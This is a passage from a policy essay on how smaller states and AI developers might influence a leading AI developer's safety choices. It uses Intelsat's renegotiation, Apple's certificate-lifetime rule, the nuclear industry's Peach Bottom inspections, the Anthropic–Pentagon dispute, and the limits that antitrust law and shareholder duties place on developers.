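Comsat's share would fall as more countries joined, but the agreement limited newcomers to 17 votes in total, so Comsat would always keep at least about 50.6 votes (61 × 0.83). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the members made most decisions unanimously. (It gives Comsat's starting share as 60.1%, apparently by mistake.) Comsat may have taken the other members' views into account, or they may have seen little point in voting against it.

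Comsat also managed the system. It prepared the budget, recommended which satellites to build, chose contractors and operated the satellites. A committee of the members set general policy and had to approve any contract above $500,000. A European member that doubted a satellite's design therefore had to argue with the manager that had recommended the satellite, knew the most about it and held 61 votes.

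The members did have some protection. Comsat had to give their representatives any information they needed for their work, and members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties. No leading AI developer has similar obligations to smaller parties.

### How the other members reduced Comsat's control

European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted Comsat's dominance partly because the interim agreement set a date for renegotiation. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the American government then had to call a conference within three months. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to have shrunk by then, which would strengthen Europe's position.

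The first conference opened in February 1969. *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) includes the case for keeping Comsat as manager. Comsat had already signed contracts on Intelsat's behalf, such as those for tracking stations in Italy and Australia, and could keep doing so. At a second conference in 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis for a draft. The United States had originally wanted both countries in Intelsat as a counterweight to the Europeans.

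The delegates agreed on a text in May 1971. Countries could sign it from 20 August that year, according to the copy published by Aerospace Corporation (2021), and it took effect in February 1973.

| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Permanent agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61%, and never below about 50.6% | At most 40%, however much the United States used the system |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
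| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |
| Assembly with one vote per country | None | Yes |

The other members can claim much of the credit for these changes. Comsat was very unlikely to give up its management role without being asked, and the treaty obliged the American government to hold the talks. The members deserve somewhat less credit for the lower American share, which would have fallen anyway as other countries used the system more.

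The United States also had reasons to compromise. It wanted developing countries to see Intelsat as a shared project rather than an American one, and it needed other countries to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations.

The renegotiation clause had a serious weakness because the interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it. The members had hoped to finish by January 1970, and each month of delay left Comsat in charge. They could have avoided this by making Comsat's share fall automatically, for example by five percentage points a year, until everyone agreed on new terms. Smaller parties in an AI coalition would do well to ask for a similar clause.

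### How far Comsat acted for Washington

Comsat was a private company that had raised $200 million from investors. The American president appointed only three of its fifteen directors. Telephone and other communications companies chose six, and public shareholders chose the other six, so the president's directors could easily lose a vote.

But the government had created Comsat, set its mandate and controlled all the rockets that could launch its satellites. The government also influenced the technology. The telephone company AT&T had planned a network of lower satellites that would mainly have served rich countries. The government wanted satellites in a high orbit, which poorer countries could use with cheaper ground stations, and Intelsat built those.

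Before the renegotiation, American officials prepared positions even on commercial subjects. *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969* lists American papers on finance, procurement and the ownership of inventions. The United States government gained goodwill abroad when it finally agreed that Comsat should stop managing Intelsat, although the company lost an important role.

Comsat's main strategic decisions therefore seem to have been largely Washington's, although the company ran the satellites day to day as a business. Washington's role helped the other members, because they could negotiate with a government that could make concessions on the company's behalf.

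They would find this harder with OpenAI or Anthropic. The US president appoints none of their directors, and no treaty obliges either company to share control. Both also had valuable models and many investors before any government thought of putting them in an international project. Comsat, by contrast, was two years old and had not yet launched a satellite when it joined Intelsat.

### Intelsat as a model for an AI project

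Forethought suggests Intelsat as a model for a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A few allies would join first under an interim agreement, and other countries could join later with less access to the technology. Votes would be weighted, but the United States would need some allied votes for important decisions.

The founders could include the release of a new model among those decisions. Allies could then hold up a release they considered unsafe, which none of them can do now. But if the founders also copied Intelsat's 60-day rule, the United States could wait two months and then proceed with the support of its closest allies.

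Forethought does not claim that the international AGI project it outlines is a good idea, and it leaves open who would join, how many votes each member would have and how to enforce the rules. It also accepts that AGI would matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which would make the United States less willing to share it. But America's allies would have more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, because American developers need Dutch and Taiwanese chip technology, whereas Comsat could have built its satellites without foreign help.

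Timing may be a bigger problem. The Europeans could wait for a renegotiation because they expected to catch up. Middle powers may instead lose leverage as the American lead in AI grows, so a poor interim deal would be riskier for them.

Forethought's later, more detailed plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also draws heavily on Intelsat. It favours a project with a monopoly on AGI, designed to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A monopoly would make each ally's vote more valuable, since no American company could build AGI outside the project. It would also leave an unhappy ally with no other project to join.

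### Apple and the web certificate forum

Intelsat's members were states or bodies that states had chosen, whereas in the CA/Browser Forum, companies set safety rules for one another. When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks the site's certificate, a digital document confirming that the site controls its web address. Companies called issuers provide certificates, and browser makers such as Apple and Google decide which issuers to trust. A proposal in the forum needs the support of two-thirds of the issuers that vote and a majority of the browser makers.

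Browser makers have long wanted website certificates to expire sooner. If a web address changes hands, its certificate can become inaccurate, and the previous owner might be able to impersonate the new one until the certificate expires. But replacing certificates more often means more work for website operators, especially those who do it by hand.

In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to about a year. All seven browser makers voted in favour, but issuers voted against it by 20 to 11, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). The proposal failed, as a similar one had in 2017, according to Helme's *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes*.

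One issuer, Entrust Datacard, objected in a message (Bailey, 2019, *Ballot SC22*) that the security problems were hypothetical and that nobody had properly analysed whether the change was worthwhile. It also cited a survey by another issuer, DigiCert, in which 81% of the customers who replied opposed the proposal.

Apple then acted alone. At the forum's February 2020 meeting, it announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates that lasted more than 398 days, according to Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020). Few websites could do without visitors who used iPhones. When the rule took effect that September, Infosecurity Magazine's *TLS Certificates Now Have 398 Day Lifespans* described 398 days as the limit for all publicly trusted certificates. The issuers had won the vote, but they could not stop Apple because the forum's rules did not oblige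 it to trust their certificates.

In 2025 Apple proposed reducing the limit to 47 days, in steps between March 2026 and March 2029. This time 25 issuers voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). At least six issuers that had opposed the 2019 proposal, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, supported the much larger cut.

They may have changed their minds about the benefits, or found it easier to replace certificates automatically. They also knew from 2020 that Apple could impose a limit without them. By taking part, they could at least help set the timetable. The forum discussed the proposal for nine weeks. The final version gave websites four years' notice of the shortest limit, whereas Apple had given about six months' notice in 2020.

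The dominant company in this case wanted the stricter safety rule, and the smaller ones resisted it. A company that controls something AI developers need could similarly impose a safety rule. A large cloud provider, for example, could refuse to host models that had not passed certain tests. Smaller states that want more testing could try to persuade that company instead of every developer. Smaller developers might welcome the added safety, but they would have to pay for the tests and could easily end up like the issuers, with a say only over the timetable.

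### The nuclear operators' institute and Peach Bottom

Companies can also influence one another through inspections. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. Its teams include staff from other operators, who can recognise bad practice because they run similar plants.

In December 1984 the institute found that performance was declining at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. A year later it gave the plant its lowest rating. The institute's president, Zack Pate, met the company's leaders and wrote to them several times, but the problems continued.

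On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down its plant. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the regulator no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would operate the plant safely. Operators had been sleeping on shift. General Electric engineers working at the plant had first reported this to the company, and went to the NRC when nothing improved.

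The company blamed the trouble mainly on the operators. Pate disagreed, and on 11 January 1988 he sent a 12-page letter to a committee of the company's board. He wrote that senior managers had long played down or ignored problems, and that the company had removed people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters.

Pate enclosed a copy for each director. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the head of the NRC. The insurer already required the company to share the institute's inspection reports, so the company could not easily keep the letter private.

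The company's president, Austin, sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January. He said it raised "no new substantive issues" but accepted that senior management was fully responsible (Austin 1988). He resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. On 7 March the company announced a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and said that its chairman and chief executive, James Everett, would retire (NRC, *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*, 1988).

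Pate's letter probably helped bring about these changes, since it blamed the people who left and the changes followed within two months. But the institute had been warning the company for three years without this result. The NRC, which alone could let the plant restart, had also rejected the company's explanation in September 1987. The letter might have achieved much less if the plant had still been earning money.

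An organisation like METR can put the same kind of criticism to a developer's board, and the White House Accord now calls for outside evaluators to report to a board committee. But no regulator can back up METR's criticism by keeping a model switched off. AI developers may also be less willing than nuclear operators to let one another's staff inspect their work, because they compete directly for customers. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in different areas, and an accident at one plant would have damaged them all.

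### How a developer differs from a government

These cases suggest comparing a leading AI developer with the American government in NATO on six points. The last column gives the smaller parties that gain influence over safety choices from each difference:

| | American government in NATO | Leading AI developer | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can leave | Few, because citizens rarely emigrate over a policy | Customers, investors and staff | Both |
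| Authority above it | None | A host state | Neither |
| Deals with rivals | Could agree to limit weapons | May break antitrust law by agreeing to slow down | Smaller developers |
| Main duty | To voters | To shareholders | Smaller states with large markets or investment funds |
| Secrecy | Kept war plans secret but shared some in joint bodies | Protects trade secrets from rivals and the public | Neither |
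| Consultation | Followed habits built up since 1949 | Follows few settled habits | Neither, so far |

### Customers, investors and staff

A smaller state can try to influence a dominant firm in ways that it cannot use with a dominant government. It can buy the firm's AI services for its hospitals and schools, and if it has an investment fund, it can buy shares. Norway's fund, which already owns shares in thousands of listed companies, could vote at a leading developer's annual meeting if the developer went public and the fund bought shares. One fund would rarely win a vote alone, but it could ask managers awkward questions and look for other investors who shared its concerns.

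Smaller developers have less money, but they can hire people who leave the leading companies. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, later moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a smaller developer. Someone like him knows how the leading companies work and whom to contact there. A company that wants to keep its best researchers also has a reason to listen to them.

In July 2026 Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees that had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month. The letter warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each was under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this research. Schulman added that he would like developers to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the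 government gets involved.

Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the letter gave employees of smaller developers equal standing with employees of the leaders. But the signatories made no demands of their own employers in it, and nobody threatened to resign.

The letter's influence is also hard to establish because several of the people it might have persuaded had signed it, including Amodei of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI. Amodei published his own pacing proposal two months later, but he evidently agreed with the idea already. The letter may have done more to show each company's leaders that their counterparts were worried too than to change their minds.

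Staff don't always favour caution. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within days. This was probably the strongest pressure that employees have put on an AI developer, and they used it to defeat directors whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. Smaller parties that rely on sympathetic staff therefore need to know what those staff would resign over.

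### The host state

A smaller party that persuades a developer's chief executive may still find that the host state wants something else, whereas a NATO ally only had to persuade the American president, who made the final decision.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the clearest example. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened either to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use emergency production powers to force it to cooperate.

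Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon then applied the label, which could also discourage military contractors from working with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer can resist its host state for a time, at least in a country with independent courts. But few companies would accept the risk, and the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. If a developer promised a smaller state never to allow a certain military use of its models, the promise would depend on the developer's willingness to go through a similar dispute. The smaller state would also need the American government's agreement.

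A host state can also protect a developer from foreign pressure, as the Trump administration has tried to do by opposing European technology rules. Smaller states can raise the matter through diplomats, while a foreign developer such as Mistral or Cohere has to ask its own government to do so.

The firm's host state could help the smaller parties if it wanted the same safeguards, because it can bind all its developers at once. The American government accepted a loss of control over Intelsat that Comsat would probably not have offered. American AI policy in 2026 gives smaller parties little reason to count on such help.

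### Antitrust law

Governments can agree to build fewer missiles, but AI developers that agree to build models more slowly may break American antitrust law, which protects competition.

The main antitrust law is the Sherman Act. Holland & Knight explain that courts automatically condemn some kinds of agreement under it, such as fixing prices or restricting output purely to reduce competition. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could see a promise by rivals to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If the court put that promise among the agreements it condemns automatically, even a very good safety reason would probably not make the promise legal.

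The legal risk of an agreement between developers therefore depends heavily on its design. If three developers promise not to start training new models before March, they limit what each can produce, which is legally dangerous. They would be much safer if they jointly paid for research on testing and each then set its own timetable. A law on cooperative research protects some joint work, but only partly. Amodei has suggested that governments could mediate between the companies or waive the antitrust rules.

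Each developer can invite outside evaluators without coordinating with anyone, so antitrust law is no obstacle to that part of his proposal. Agreements between rivals to restrain themselves are riskier. If a developer offers to work at half pace for as long as the leader stops, and the leader accepts, a prosecutor could take an interest in the agreement.

This does little harm to most smaller developers, since a company far behind the leaders gains little by offering to slow down. The law may even help them, because they could complain to the authorities or sue if the leaders privately agreed on a freeze that kept everyone else behind. The leaders therefore have a reason to involve smaller developers early and make sure the terms do not shut them out.

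Smaller states are in a weaker position. If they ask for a joint slowdown, a leading developer can reply that its lawyers forbid it, which may well be true, and a foreign government cannot waive American law. It can pass a law requiring a longer test, which each developer can comply with separately, but few smaller states have a large enough market to make that effective.

### Duties to shareholders

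A government can accept a disadvantage for the sake of an alliance if voters will tolerate it, but a company's directors have duties to its shareholders. Holland & Knight lists these duties among the legal risks of pacing. They leave directors more freedom than a developer might admit, because American courts usually let directors decide what is good for a company. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest alongside profit.

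Directors still need a reason they can defend to investors, and a large customer can supply one. If a group of governments will buy a developer's models only after 60 days of testing, the directors can justify the delay by the sales it brings. A country with a small market can offer few sales unless it joins others, and a smaller developer is rarely a large enough customer. Philadelphia Electric's insurer similarly gave the company a financial reason to take the institute's inspections seriously.

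Duties to investors can also lead a firm to disclose useful information, such as Anthropic's filing about its training delay. A smaller state could read these free filings before believing a developer's account of its plans.

### Secrecy and notice

During the Cold War the United States kept many plans from its allies but showed some to the Nuclear Planning Group. The allies also had officers in joint headquarters who could form their own impressions. A developer has stronger commercial reasons for secrecy, since its trade secrets may be worth billions to a rival. Although Microsoft and OpenAI were close partners, Microsoft bypassed their joint safety board and at first denied having tested the model.

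Smaller developers can understand a technical report better than most foreign ministries, but the leaders want to hide it from competitors, including them. A ministry is less of a commercial threat but may have no one who knows what to ask for. Both could accept an independent reviewer who sees the secrets and reports only the safety findings. The institute's reports on Peach Bottom were also confidential, but they had an effect once they reached directors, an insurer and a regulator.

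The two sides also lack settled ways of consulting each other. An American president who ignored NATO was breaking rules his own government had accepted, but a developer that releases a model without telling Norway breaks no rule and may not know whom to tell. OpenAI, for example, notified Australia of the breach of Australian government websites through a public email inbox.

Companies that deal with each other for long enough can develop such habits. The certificate forum requires at least seven days of discussion before a vote, and everyone knows where to send an objection. Intelsat's committee had a fixed membership and the 60-day period for difficult decisions. Both procedures gave weaker members time to prepare and find allies, though neither stopped the strongest company from getting its way when it was determined to.

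Smaller states could ask each leading developer for a named contact, a fixed period of notice before a major release, and a written answer to any safety concern they raise. The last request resembles NATO's 1956 rule that a government rejecting a consensus should explain why. A developer could grant all three without revealing a trade secret or seeking its rivals' consent. Smaller developers could ask for the same notice, though a leading developer would probably give competitors less time than governments.
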